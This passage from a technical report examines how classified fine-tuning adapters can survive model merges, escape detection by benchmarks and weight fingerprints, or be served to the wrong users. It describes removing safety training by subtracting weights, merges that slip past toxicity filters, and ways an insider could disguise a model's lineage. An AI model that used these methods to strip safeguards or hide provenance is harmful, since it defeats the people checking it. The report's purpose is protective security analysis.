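Subtracting the adapter from the merged weights is less reliable. If the merge was a plain sum, subtraction restores the intended model apart from rounding. In a TIES merge, as the worked example shows, the classified adapter may have affected which of the other adapters' changes survived. If the developer trained the model after the merge, that training adjusted the weights to fit the classified adapter, and subtraction leaves those adjustments in place. These three errors can leave small differences that depend on the classified adapter, so the result keeps its parents' label until someone reviews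 it.

Researchers also subtract changes deliberately to weaken an unwanted behaviour. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that aggressive use of this technique to remove bias often makes a model less fluent and worse at its tasks. It also reports that subtracting the change made by safety training can remove the model's safeguards.

An adapter merged with a negative coefficient still changes the merged model. Aharon and colleagues searched for the best coefficients for four public adapters and found that −0.5 for the mathematics adapter gave the highest score on a sample of mathematics problems. The resulting model contains half of that adapter's change with the sign reversed. If the adapter had been trained on classified data, the merged model would inherit the adapter's label, just as it would with a coefficient of +0.5.

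### Why ordinary tests may not reveal the adapter

Before a release, developers normally check that a merge has not damaged the model's general abilities. Aharon's team ran such checks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after merging four public adapters, for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. They used GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

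| Coefficient for all four adapters | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no merge) | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| 0.3 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 17.4 |
| 0.5 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |

At a coefficient of 0.5, the GSM8K score was 0.2 points below the original, well within the standard error of 1.3 points. A developer who looked only at that result would have no sign that the model contained four extra adapters. A developer also could not use the score to estimate how much of an adapter was present, because the score was lower at 0.3 than at 0.5, although the adapters were weaker.

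The HumanEval score did drop, by 6.7 points at a coefficient of 0.5. That is 11 problems out of 164, and the drop could partly be chance because each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Even a definite drop would not show that a classified adapter had been merged, because merging public adapters also lowers scores. At full strength, the four public adapters in this test together lowered the HumanEval score by 18.3 points.

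Individual adapters can be even harder to notice. The medical adapter, applied alone at full strength, raised the GSM8K score by 1.6 points, which the researchers treat as noise. There is no particular reason to expect medical training to affect school mathematics, and the same may be true of training on weapons reports.

Aharon and colleagues measured how much a model forgets after a merge, not how well a merge hides an adapter. They caution that the near-perfect GSM8K result partly reflects their choice of adapters, none of which clearly improved GSM8K alone, and that they ran merges on only two families of models, with 7 to 8 billion weights. The result was similar on the second family, Mistral, where the model scored 49.2 per cent on GSM8K with two adapters merged at a coefficient of 0.5, against 49.8 per cent unmerged. They also note that an adapter can pass their checks on its base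 model and size and still be harmful.

The patient-record experiment gives stronger evidence because its adapters demonstrably held new facts. Rakotonirina's team tested a sample of the document adapters on GSM8K, HumanEval, a test of following instructions and a test of general knowledge. The LoRA adapters kept the base model's scores at every size tested. A model can therefore store most of a confidential document and still score the same as its base model on standard tests.

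To find out whether a merged model retains particular facts, a developer has to ask it about them. Pulici and colleagues show two ways such a test can mislead. If the prompt includes the source document, the merged model will score well by reading it, so the result shows almost nothing about what the weights contain. The number format also matters. In their first runs, merging each adapter into a 16-bit copy of the base model gave a gain in recall 0.045 higher than applying it to the compressed 4-bit copy it had been trained on. An examiner should therefore test the model in the same format as the released files, since a test on a compressed copy could miss facts that the released model would reveal.

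Dilution also weakens the evidence examiners get from questioning a merged model. Suppose a cleared examiner asks M2 a thousand questions about the classified reports and gets no correct answers. That result would be expected from a model with no classified ancestor, but for M2 it could mean that the classified adapter stored little or that the public adapter interferes with what it stored. The examiner cannot tell which by questioning M2, but can question A2, the classified adapter, at full strength on the base model. If A2 answers correctly, M2 includes a weakened copy of an adapter that contains classified information, and the laboratory should treat M2 accordingly.

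### What merging does to safeguards

Merging can weaken a model's training to refuse dangerous requests while leaving its knowledge intact. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this by mixing two public base models with their instruction-trained versions, in proportions from 10 to 90 per cent. As the base model's share rose, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level, but scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, stayed nearly flat. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the two models, scored between 60 and 62 per cent on WMDP throughout.

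The flat scores are consistent with the steep losses in the document experiments. A base model and its instruction-trained version already share almost all of their knowledge, so mixing them in any proportion keeps it. A document adapter's facts are in only one of the models being merged, so merging can weaken them.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also argues that such a merge adds no new risk for the community, because anyone can already download the base model. This argument holds when all the parents are public, but not when one is a classified adapter. The merged model could then contain facts that no public model has and be less likely to refuse requests for them.

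Aharon and colleagues cite Hammoud and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, as showing that a single poorly trained model can destabilise a merge. The 2024 paper predates the adapters and most of the models in the 2026 experiments, and it concerns a merged model's behaviour more than its recall of particular documents. Unsafe behaviour and recall of weapons reports could occur together, since an adapter trained on those reports would probably not have been trained to refuse questions about them.

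Automatic filters may not detect the change in behaviour. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports a small but important set of failures when researchers merged models by plain arithmetic and gave them harmful and dual-use prompts. The answers often scored too low on a toxicity classifier to trigger a refusal, even though other measurements showed the model had moved away from its safety-trained parent. A calm, accurate answer containing a classified figure would be even less likely to trigger a toxicity filter, because nothing in it is offensive.

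### How common merging is

People who publish open models routinely merge them. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a large, active community with its own software, mergekit, and merged models on public leaderboards. Commercial developers also average models, for example by combining versions of a model trained with different data or settings. The technique has also reached government work, in the weapons laboratories' federated prototype.

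Repeated averaging can make an adapter's contribution very small without removing it. Suppose a developer prepares each release by averaging the previous one with a newly trained model that starts from the original public base. If the first release contains a classified adapter at a coefficient of 0.3, the next contains it at 0.15, and after five more rounds the coefficient is below 0.01. By then few users could get any of the adapter's knowledge by asking, and rounding would have erased some of its changes. But every release keeps the classification label until an authorised reviewer lowers it or the developer can show that nothing from the adapter remains in the file.

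The number of adapters in a merge is also growing beyond what a person can check by eye. Aharon and colleagues describe a 2026 project, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, that reused about 1,000 public adapters made for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers filtered out adapters whose matrices had the wrong shape or contained invalid numbers, but these checks would not detect that an adapter had been trained on classified reports.

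## Can a classified ancestor be found from the weights when the records are missing?

When a model's lineage record is missing, its weights still hold evidence of where it came from. Fine-tuning gives the file an unrelated hash but leaves most weights close to their old values, so a fingerprint made from samples or statistics of the weights stays similar. Published fingerprints are good at identifying a model's public base. Finding one classified adapter inside a model is harder, because the tester needs a fingerprint of that adapter, and the fingerprint may itself be classified.

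### How modelDNA compares two models

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights only a short distance. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging methods for a decision-making model, one fine-tuning run moved the weights by 6.34. Their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) was 1,427, so the change was about 0.4 per cent. If the change pointed in a direction unrelated to the original weights, the cosine between the two versions would be about 0.99999. Two models of the same shape that started from different random weights have a cosine near 0.

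The modelDNA tool, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, makes this kind of comparison without downloading the whole model. For a model of 7 billion weights it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes. From each large matrix it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. The positions of the blocks depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape and can compare them number by number. It then calculates four signals:

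1. The spread (standard deviation) of the weights in each attention and feed-forward matrix. Plotted layer by layer, these values form a curve that changes little with further training.
2. The model's short lists of weights, such as the scaling factors applied between layers, which the tool reads in full.
3. The sampled weights themselves, compared by cosine.
4. The 32 largest singular values of selected matrices. These measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along its main directions, and they stay the same if someone reorders or rotates the matrix.

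A formula fitted to artificial examples combines the four signals into a probability that the model descends from a given candidate. At 0.90 or above, the tool reports descent. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

Compression barely affects the comparison of sampled weights. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

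Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 public models whose developers had documented the parents, and compared each with 8 candidate bases. The tool made no errors on the 13 true pairs and 107 false pairs they scored. The lowest probability for a true pair was 0.94 and the highest for a false pair was 0.66. They left the other two models out of the score because the tool was not designed to handle them. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported no match for it, although one of the candidates is its parent. The other was a copy compressed in a format that the tool cannot unpack, so it gave no verdict.

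### Reading a merge recipe from the weights

A merged model's weights are a weighted sum of its parents' weights, and so are samples taken at the same positions. Let y be the sample from the merged model, x₀ the sample from the shared base, and x₁ to x_N the samples from the other parents. Then

y ≈ α₀·x₀ + α₁·x₁ + … + α_N·x_N, with α₀ + α₁ + … + α_N = 1

The proportions must add up to 1 even when the merge coefficients do not, because the base makes up the difference. M2, the model from the eight-artifact example that includes a classified adapter at 0.3, can be written as a mixture of three complete models:

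B0 + A1 + 0.3·A2 = −0.3·B0 + 1·(B0 + A1) + 0.3·(B0 + A2)

Here −0.3 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.

The fit fails without this constraint. The parents are so alike, with cosines of 0.99 and above, that many different sets of proportions fit almost equally well, and small rounding errors decide which one comes out best. With the constraint, the tool can subtract the base from every sample:

y − x₀ ≈ α₁·(x₁ − x₀) + … + α_N·(x_N − x₀)

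Only the changes made by fine-tuning remain. Changes from separate training runs point in nearly unrelated directions, so usually only one set of proportions fits well.

The method worked on merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B combines three models by DARE and TIES in published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with a largest error of 0.011. Another merge combined two parents in proportions that varied by layer. The recovered proportions for its attention matrices followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999.

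Adding another parent always improves the fit a little, so a good fit alone does not prove that a model is a merge. The tool therefore measures the gain, the share of the best single parent's mismatch that disappears when the other parents are added. The gain is near 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned. It is about 0.25 for a sibling, a model that is not a merge but shares a base with one of the candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold for reporting a merge at 0.30, just above the value for siblings. Monarch's gain was only 0.219 because DARE had randomly dropped some of the weight changes, so the tool recovered the right proportions but labelled the model ambiguous.

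The result also depends on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when the list contained Monarch and two decoys, the fit gave Monarch a proportion of 1.000. This suggests that the method could find a reused classified checkpoint if the laboratory had kept the checkpoint's fingerprint. When the list left out Monarch, the fit gave one of AlphaMonarch's more distant ancestors a proportion of 0.44, which does not match any real recipe. A laboratory that searched only public models could get a similarly plausible but wrong answer.

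### Fingerprints that survive rearrangement

Comparing weights number by number fails if someone has reordered them. A feed-forward block in a language model multiplies its input by a matrix W_in, applies a simple function, multiplies by a second matrix W_out and adds the result to the input. Anyone can reorder the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way without changing the model's answers.

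Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by fingerprinting the product of the two matrices, in which the shuffling cancels out. Their method has four steps:

1. For each block, calculate M = W_out · W_in, a square matrix with d rows.
2. Subtract the part that trained models of this type have in common: R = M − (t/d)·I, where t is the sum of M's diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix.
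3. Scale R to length 1 and calculate its cosine with the matching block of the other model.
4. Average the cosines over all blocks.

Without the second step, independently trained models look slightly related. In one test, subtracting the common part reduced their average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Thakur and Khoury tested the score on small GPT-2-type models with about 30 million weights. They compared each of three original models with its descendants and with models that inherited none of its weights.

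| Model compared with the original | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 0.999 |
| Copy with a rank-8 adapter merged in | 0.998 |
| Copy fine-tuned for one more pass over the data | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30 to 70 per cent of its weights removed | 0.937 |
| Model trained independently | 0.003 |
| Model trained from scratch to imitate the original | 0.002 |

The gap between related and unrelated models also held for larger public models. Compared with LLaMA-2-7B, the chat version scored 0.995, while seven independently trained models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less. Code Llama, which its developers trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. A public model trained for a long time from a classified checkpoint might have a similarly reduced score against that checkpoint.

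These results rest on few independent examples. The GPT-2 comparison has 45 pairs, but they all come from three original models. The method also only works on two models with the same depth and width. Its score cannot show which of the two is the ancestor.

Thakur and Khoury also tested partial inheritance by blending small networks with unrelated ones in proportions of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. The score rose steadily with the share inherited. In this test they counted a network as related only if at least half of it came from the original, whereas the labelling rule sets no minimum share.

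### Why a shared base makes the search harder

Most of these tests show whether a model descends from a particular base. A clean release and a contaminated one usually descend from the same base, so the tests give the same result for both. M1, which contains only the public adapter, and M2, which also contains the classified one, would both be correctly identified as fine-tuned versions of B0.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, show that existing fingerprints barely distinguish models that share a base. They compared nine fine-tuned models with their bases using three earlier methods, and every score was between 0.997 and 1.000. Their own method takes the 256 directions in which each matrix acts most strongly, in the base and in the fine-tuned model, and measures how far the least aligned of them have turned. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 after fine-tuning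 on a tenth of a public set of instructions and 0.889 after fine-tuning on the whole set.

This could help a reviewer notice that someone trained a model on more data than its record lists. But the score reflects the amount and type of training, not the subject. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 0.814, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a smaller public model, scored 0.208. A low score is therefore normal for a public release.

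A tool can also mistake a lightly fine-tuned model for a compressed copy of its base. In modelDNA's benchmark, the sampled weights of one public fine-tune had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with those of its base, and the tool labelled it a quantized copy. Q, the compressed version of M2, could likewise be mistaken for a compressed copy of the public model.

When the laboratory knows which public parts a model should contain, it can subtract them all and examine the remainder:

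M1 − B0 − A1 = 0
M2 − B0 − A1 = 0.3·A2

This check requires no classified fingerprint, and any large remainder is a reason to stop the release. It works best on plain sums, because quantization, DARE and further training also leave remainders. Monarch's gain was 0.219, so even the correct parents left more than three quarters of the mismatch unexplained. If the records are missing altogether, the laboratory may not know which public adapters to subtract.

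### Searching for one known adapter

A laboratory that still has the classified adapter can search for it directly. Let D be the difference between the release and its base, and Δ the adapter's change to the base. The estimated merge coefficient is

λ ≈ (D · Δ) / (Δ · Δ)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If D contains the adapter at 0.3 together with other adapters, the estimate is 0.3 plus a small error from any overlap between their directions. With adapters of equal size and the average cosine of 0.0066 that Pulici and colleagues found between their Wikipedia adapters, the estimate would be about 0.307 for M2 and 0.007 for M1, which are easy to tell apart.

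Kawamoto and colleagues tested such a search on 168 adapters for image classifiers, from three training runs for each pairing of seven base models and eight tasks. They combined two, four or seven adapters, multiplied the target adapter by a coefficient between 0.25 and 2, and compressed the sum to rank 16. The search perfectly separated mixtures that contained the target from those that simply lacked it.

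The test did much worse when the adapter was replaced with a twin, meaning one trained separately on the same task and base. The best version of the test scored a genuine mixture higher than a mixture containing a twin only 78 per cent of the time. With the threshold set to allow about 5 per cent false alarms, it detected 52 per cent of the genuine mixtures. Twins are hard to tell apart because their changes to the weights point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.424, against 0.014 for adapters trained on different tasks for the same base.

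This confusion matters less for classified data than for proving who owns an adapter. A twin trained on the same classified reports is also classified, so flagging it would be correct. It would be a false alarm only if the twin had learned from public material on the same subject. A laboratory that has lost an adapter but kept its training data might even be able to use the similarity, by training a replacement and searching with that. If the two adapters were of equal size and had a cosine of 0.424, an original merged at 0.3 would appear at about 0.13.

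These figures may not apply to language models, partly because the adapters in a real merge normally share one base model. They may therefore overlap more than Kawamoto's adapters, which came from different base models.

### Weak merges and later training

The overlap between adapters limits how small a contribution the search can find. The Wikipedia adapters had cosines between 0.004 and 0.013, so a clean release with one public adapter of the same size would give an estimate in that range. A release that also contained the classified adapter at 0.01 would give 0.014 to 0.023, just above the clean range. At 0.005 it would give 0.009 to 0.018, which overlaps the clean range, so some contaminated releases would look the same as clean ones. If the laboratory has the public adapters, fitting them at the same time would remove much of this error.

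Repeated averaging can push an adapter below this limit. In the earlier example, the coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0.0047 after six rounds. If the laboratory kept the older releases, testing them would give it a much better chance of finding the adapter.

Training after the merge also lowers the gain. Suppose a developer fine-tunes M2, and the new change is unrelated to A2's and as large as A2's at full strength. Adding A2 to the list of candidates would then remove only about 4 per cent of the remaining mismatch, or 8 per cent if the mismatch is measured by squared distance. Both are far below modelDNA's threshold of 0.30, which A2 would reach only if it had been merged at a coefficient of about 1.0, or 0.65 by the squared measure. The estimated coefficient would still be close to 0.3, so a laboratory looking for contamination should examine the coefficients and ignore the label.

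### How many contaminated models could a test miss?

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA for public disputes about copying, such as the one in July 2025, when an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied this. The worst error in such a dispute is a false accusation, so if the tool cannot calculate one of the four signals, it fills in the average value for unrelated models, which pushes the result towards "no match".

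A release gate, the set of checks a model must pass before it leaves the developer, needs the opposite settings, because nobody can recall a contaminated model once it is released. The gate should treat a missing signal or an inconclusive verdict as a failure until someone explains it. It could also use a lower threshold, since any value between 0.66 and 0.94 would have separated true and false pairs without error on the published benchmark.

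A perfect score on 13 true pairs is weak evidence of a low miss rate. If the tool misses a fraction m of true descendants, the chance of no misses in 13 independent trials is

(1 − m)¹³

A tool that misses a fraction m of true pairs has a 5 per cent chance of catching all 13 in the benchmark when m = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21. The benchmark therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the tool misses fewer than about 21 per cent of true pairs. The same calculation for the 107 false pairs limits the false-alarm rate to about 2.8 per cent. The evidence is much stronger on false alarms than on misses, which matter more at a release gate.

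The upper limit on the miss rate is higher if the two excluded models count. A gate could stop the compressed copy because the tool gave no verdict on it, but SOLAR-10.7B would be a miss. One miss in 15 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 28 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need to check 299 true descendants without a miss.

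These limits assume that the test models are independent and resemble the releases that a gate would check. They also concern descent from a public base. No published benchmark measures how often a test misses a classified adapter merged into a language model, but the rate could be high, since the image-classifier experiment missed 48 per cent of genuine mixtures in its hardest comparison. A test that caught only half of the contaminated models would still be worth running when records are missing, provided nobody accepted a pass as a substitute for the record.

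### Is the fingerprint itself classified?

Unlike a hash, a fingerprint made of sampled weights may reveal a great deal about a classified adapter. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each block that modelDNA reads covers about four rows, so 32 blocks cover about 128. If the matrix is a public base with a rank-16 classified adapter merged into it, subtracting the base leaves those rows of B·A. Each is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A, so 16 independent ones are enough to recover A, apart from rounding and an arbitrary remixing of its rows.

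A laboratory that saved everything the tool reads would therefore save the equivalent of all of A and about 3 per cent of B. The fingerprints that modelDNA stores are much smaller, about 1.5 megabytes for a whole model after compression, and would reveal less, but they still contain actual weights.

Researchers have shown that weights can reveal what a model learned from:

- Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a program to predict features of an adapter's training data from its weights alone. For adapters trained on photographs of faces, it ranked a feature that was present above one that was absent about 90 per cent of the time. For language adapters trained on different emotions, the figure was 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The program also predicted language adapters' scores on a set of science questions, with a correlation of 0.99.
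- Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to pick out public documents similar to its training data. A news classifier trained on the documents they picked reached 80 per cent accuracy, against 65 per cent with random documents and 88 per cent for the expert benchmark.
- *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate the proportions of different kinds of data in a model's training from the geometry of its weights. The researchers tested it on GPT-2-Small, an early language model.

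These methods use complete weights or more information than a small fingerprint holds, so they do not show that someone could extract a weapons secret from a fingerprint, but they make it hard to argue that sampled weights reveal nothing. A match with public papers on one physical process could alone reveal what a weapons laboratory was working on. Under the rules for matter that potentially contains Restricted Data, the laboratory should protect the fingerprint at the adapter's classification level until the Energy Department has reviewed it.

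Summary statistics, such as the size of each matrix's change or its singular values, would reveal less than sampled weights, but they are also worse at telling models apart. When Kawamoto and colleagues tried to identify the base models of 168 adapters using references trained on other tasks, sizes and singular values identified the right base model for only about a quarter of the adapters, while cosines between the full changes identified it for all of them.

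The simplest solution is for staff to carry a copy of the planned release into the classified network, compare it there with the original adapters, and send back only a pass or a fail. The laboratory can then compare every weight, so it doesn't need small fingerprints. As with a match on the hash blocklist, a fail would itself be sensitive, because it would confirm that the file contains classified weights.

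### Disguised and indirect descendants

Someone who steals a model can try to defeat these tests by reordering or rotating the weights, which spoils three of modelDNA's four signals and leaves only the singular values. Thakur and Khoury's score stays the same when someone reorders or rescales the hidden units, but it can't help find an adapter on a shared base. For that, the examiner must first restore the original order by matching each unit to its counterpart in the public base. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, a matching method that also handled rescaling took 388 milliseconds for a pair of small models, compared with 5 milliseconds for their score. The extra time is short enough for a release gate.

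Routine file conversion can make a model's ancestry harder to detect. When developers convert Llama-type models to GGUF, the software reorders the rows of some attention matrices. Bin Adil and Aamir had to reverse this step before their comparison worked. A laboratory that wrote its own test without knowing about the reordering could miss a classified model that nobody had tried to hide.

Thakur and Khoury also tried to suppress their own signal by adjusting a small network's weights until it looked unrelated to its parent. Lowering the signal to the level of an independent network raised the network's error by 1.5 per cent, and lowering it reliably below that level raised the error by 12 per cent. An insider willing to accept a slightly worse model might therefore succeed, though the researchers did not try the attack on a language model.

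The laboratory could plant a marker in advance by training every classified adapter to answer a secret phrase with a meaningless string. Examiners could then type the phrase into any suspicious model, but the marker might not survive later changes to the weights. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of such markers in image classifiers, which found none that reliably survived both fine-tuning and the removal of weights. A merge could also weaken the marker along with the adapter's other knowledge.

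Comparing weights cannot identify a model that learned from a classified model's answers. Thakur and Khoury trained student models to imitate a teacher model. The students matched the teacher's top prediction 79 per cent of the time, 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did, but the students' lineage scores were no higher.

A search for A2 would also miss P, which inherits its label through A3 and contains none of A2's change. A search for A3 could succeed, but A3 was trained only on public data, so nobody would know to search for it without its lineage record.

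## How could a live system load the wrong adapter?

A developer can check every file before a release and still expose a classified adapter if the live system applies it to the wrong person's request. This can happen when one server adds a different adapter to a shared base model for each request. Users can get answers from weights they are not cleared to use if a request has the wrong adapter name, the right name points to the wrong file, or the request goes to the wrong server.

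### One base model, many adapters

A developer who serves only one adapter can merge it into the base model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 review, notes that this adds no delay, because the merged model has no more weights than the base. But each merged model is a full copy, so 25 merged versions of a 14-gigabyte model would need 350 gigabytes of memory, while one copy of the base and 25 separate 17-megabyte adapters would need about 14.4 gigabytes.

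*LoRA Land* (2024) describes a website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from a single graphics processor (GPU), loading each adapter from storage when a request needed it. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters. It keeps them all in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests use. It also predicts from the queue which adapters the next group of requests will need and copies them in advance.

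The server leaves the base matrix W unchanged and adds the adapter's effect during the computation:

output = W·x + (α/r)·B·(A·x)

Here x is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix from the previous step. The GPU can calculate W·x for many users at once because they all share W, then calculate the second term separately for each user's adapter. For the rank-16 adapter described earlier, the second term takes 128 times fewer multiplications than the first.

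A single request goes through the following steps:

1. The user's program sends a prompt, the name of a model and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account.
2. A router picks one of the servers that run the model.
3. The server looks up the name in a table to find the adapter's file.
4. If the adapter is not in memory, the server loads it.
5. The server checks whether it has already processed another prompt with the same opening, so that it can reuse the work.
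6. The GPU calculates the shared term for the whole group of requests and the adapter term for each one.
7. The server picks the next word piece, repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, and returns the text.

The small matrices from the earlier merge example can also show a mistake in the sixth step. W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), B has entries 1 and 2, A has entries 0.1 and 0.2, and α and r are both 1. If x is (1, 1), a user of the base model should get (1, 1). A·x is 0.3, so a user of the adapter should get (1, 1) + (0.3, 0.6) = (1.3, 1.6). Only a table that matches each request in the group to an adapter separates the two users. If the table wrongly matches the base model user's request to the adapter, that user gets (1.3, 1.6), and the server reports no error.

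Serving software has had bugs in this table. The developer pokerfaceSad, in *[Bug]: Wrong lora mapping during prompt logprobs computing*, reported that vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, used the wrong table when calculating the probability the model assigned to each word of the user's prompt. This could cause incorrect probabilities or mismatched matrix sizes. The report does not describe anyone receiving another customer's answer.

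Users can also cause a mismatch. SGLang, another serving program, lets a client send a list of prompts with a matching list of adapter names, according to SGLang's *LoRA Serving*. If a client program dropped one name and padded the end of the list to keep its length, every later prompt would go to the wrong adapter.

### A name that leads to the wrong file or base

An operator who starts a vLLM server gives it a list of adapter names and file paths. Users then request an adapter by putting its name in the field that normally holds the model's name, according to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*. If someone replaces the file at one of those paths, the same name will refer to the new weights after the server restarts.

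An adapter's weights can also change while the server is running. vLLM has an option to replace them and keep the adapter's name, which is useful in training setups that update an adapter continuously. An engineer who gave the wrong path for such an update could load a classified adapter under a name that hundreds of people already use.

Each adapter in vLLM also has a numerical ID. The ID must be unique, but vLLM does not currently enforce this, according to the documentation for its request format. By default, vLLM loads an adapter only if it is not already in memory. If a program gave a public adapter the same ID as a classified one already in memory, the server might therefore answer using the classified one.

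Applying an adapter to the wrong base usually just makes the answers worse, as in the merge where an adapter for Llama 3 damaged a Llama 3.1 model. vLLM doesn't require operators to name an adapter's base, and it uses the name mainly to display the parent in the server's list of models. Some adapters for mixture-of-experts models, which split their work among many sub-networks, come in two layouts. If the operator declares the wrong one, vLLM loads the weights into the wrong places and produces garbage without reporting an error.

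Applying a public adapter to the wrong base can also cause a spill. In the eight-artifact example, A1 is a public adapter trained for the public base B0, and M2 is a merged model that contains a classified adapter. If a server applied A1 to M2, users would be querying M2. Checking only the adapter's label would not prevent this, because A1 is public.

### Adapters loaded while the server is running

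vLLM can accept new adapters without a restart. Someone sends the server a name and a path, and it loads the file. Another option, called a resolver, needs no separate instruction. When a request contains a name that the server does not recognise, the resolver searches a local folder, a storage service or the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and vLLM loads the first matching adapter it finds. That adapter then stays available to later requests.

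Suppose a laboratory has a public adapter called "v3-final" in one store and a classified adapter with the same name in another. If a server has a resolver for both stores, a user who asks for "v3-final" could get either. The server will load the file without human review, and the user will not know that two adapters share the name.

Run-time loading of adapters is off by default in vLLM, and its developers now advise against using it in production except in an "isolated, fully trusted environment". An older version of the documentation gave the reason that users may take part in managing the adapters. Some systems built on vLLM still depend on the feature. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* lists enabling it as a requirement, and NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes similar loading from local or remote storage in Dynamo, its software for distributing requests among servers.

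A classified network can fail to meet vLLM's condition even if it has no connection to the internet. The network is isolated, but its users are not fully trusted in the relevant sense if only some of them are allowed to see nuclear weapons data.

### Cached computation

When a model processes a prompt, it calculates a set of intermediate values for each word piece and keeps them while it writes the answer. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, so servers save these values and reuse them for later prompts with the same opening. The values depend on the weights, so those calculated with a classified adapter differ from those calculated with the base model alone, and a server should not use them for a public request.

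vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how the software keeps them apart. It divides the prompt into blocks and identifies each block by a hash of its text, the text before it and extra details such as the adapter's ID. Before version 0.11, two different blocks could in principle have the same hash. The default is now SHA-256, which removes that risk for practical purposes, but operators can still choose a faster function with weaker guarantees.

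The adapter's ID protects the cache only if it always stands for the same weights. If an engineer replaces an adapter but keeps its ID, the server will match old saved values to new requests unless it also clears them. An uncleared user whose request reused values calculated with a classified adapter would probably learn very little, since the values describe the user's own prompt. But the adapter would still have influenced the answer, so the answer would be classified under the labelling rule.

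Some systems deliberately reuse saved values across adapters. *Efficient Multi-Adapter Serving via Activated LoRA Cache Reuse* (2025) modifies vLLM so that the base model can share them with adapters that take effect only from a certain point in the prompt. The values before that point are the same as the base model's, so sharing them is safe as long as the software identifies the point correctly. A laboratory could also allow reuse in one direction only, from a public base model to a classified adapter.

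Caching can also reveal what other people have typed. The server replies faster to a prompt whose opening it has already processed, so a user could test a guess at the first lines of a secret report by timing the response. vLLM lets operators prevent this by adding a different value, called a salt, to the hash for each group of users, so that groups cannot reuse one another's cached work.

### Requests sent to the wrong server

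Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the best public account of a routing error. On 5 August 2025, the company's systems began sending about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic among servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

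The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages would probably go there too. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and took two more weeks to roll it out on every platform.

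The incident involved servers with the wrong configuration, not the wrong adapter, and Anthropic did not report that any user received confidential information. But it shows that an experienced company can send requests to the wrong servers for weeks before finding the cause. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, and it began investigating because users complained about poor answers. Two other bugs at the same time made the complaints harder to interpret.

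Users might not complain if a live system loaded a classified adapter by mistake. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' experiments, adapters that held confidential-style documents left the base model's scores on ordinary tests unchanged. A public user routed to such an adapter could ask about cooking or programming for a month without noticing anything. Sticky routing would matter more here, because a curious user who did notice could keep questioning the same server.

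### A valid key in the wrong hands

A server that works as designed can also give a stranger access to a private model if a credential leaks. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on 1 May that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published an API key in a GitHub repository. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, found that the key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, including one named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04".

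GitGuardian had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The repository disappeared a few hours later. GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier said that some of the models appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. xAI did not respond to a request for comment. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who first publicised the leak, saw no indication that the key gave access to federal government data.

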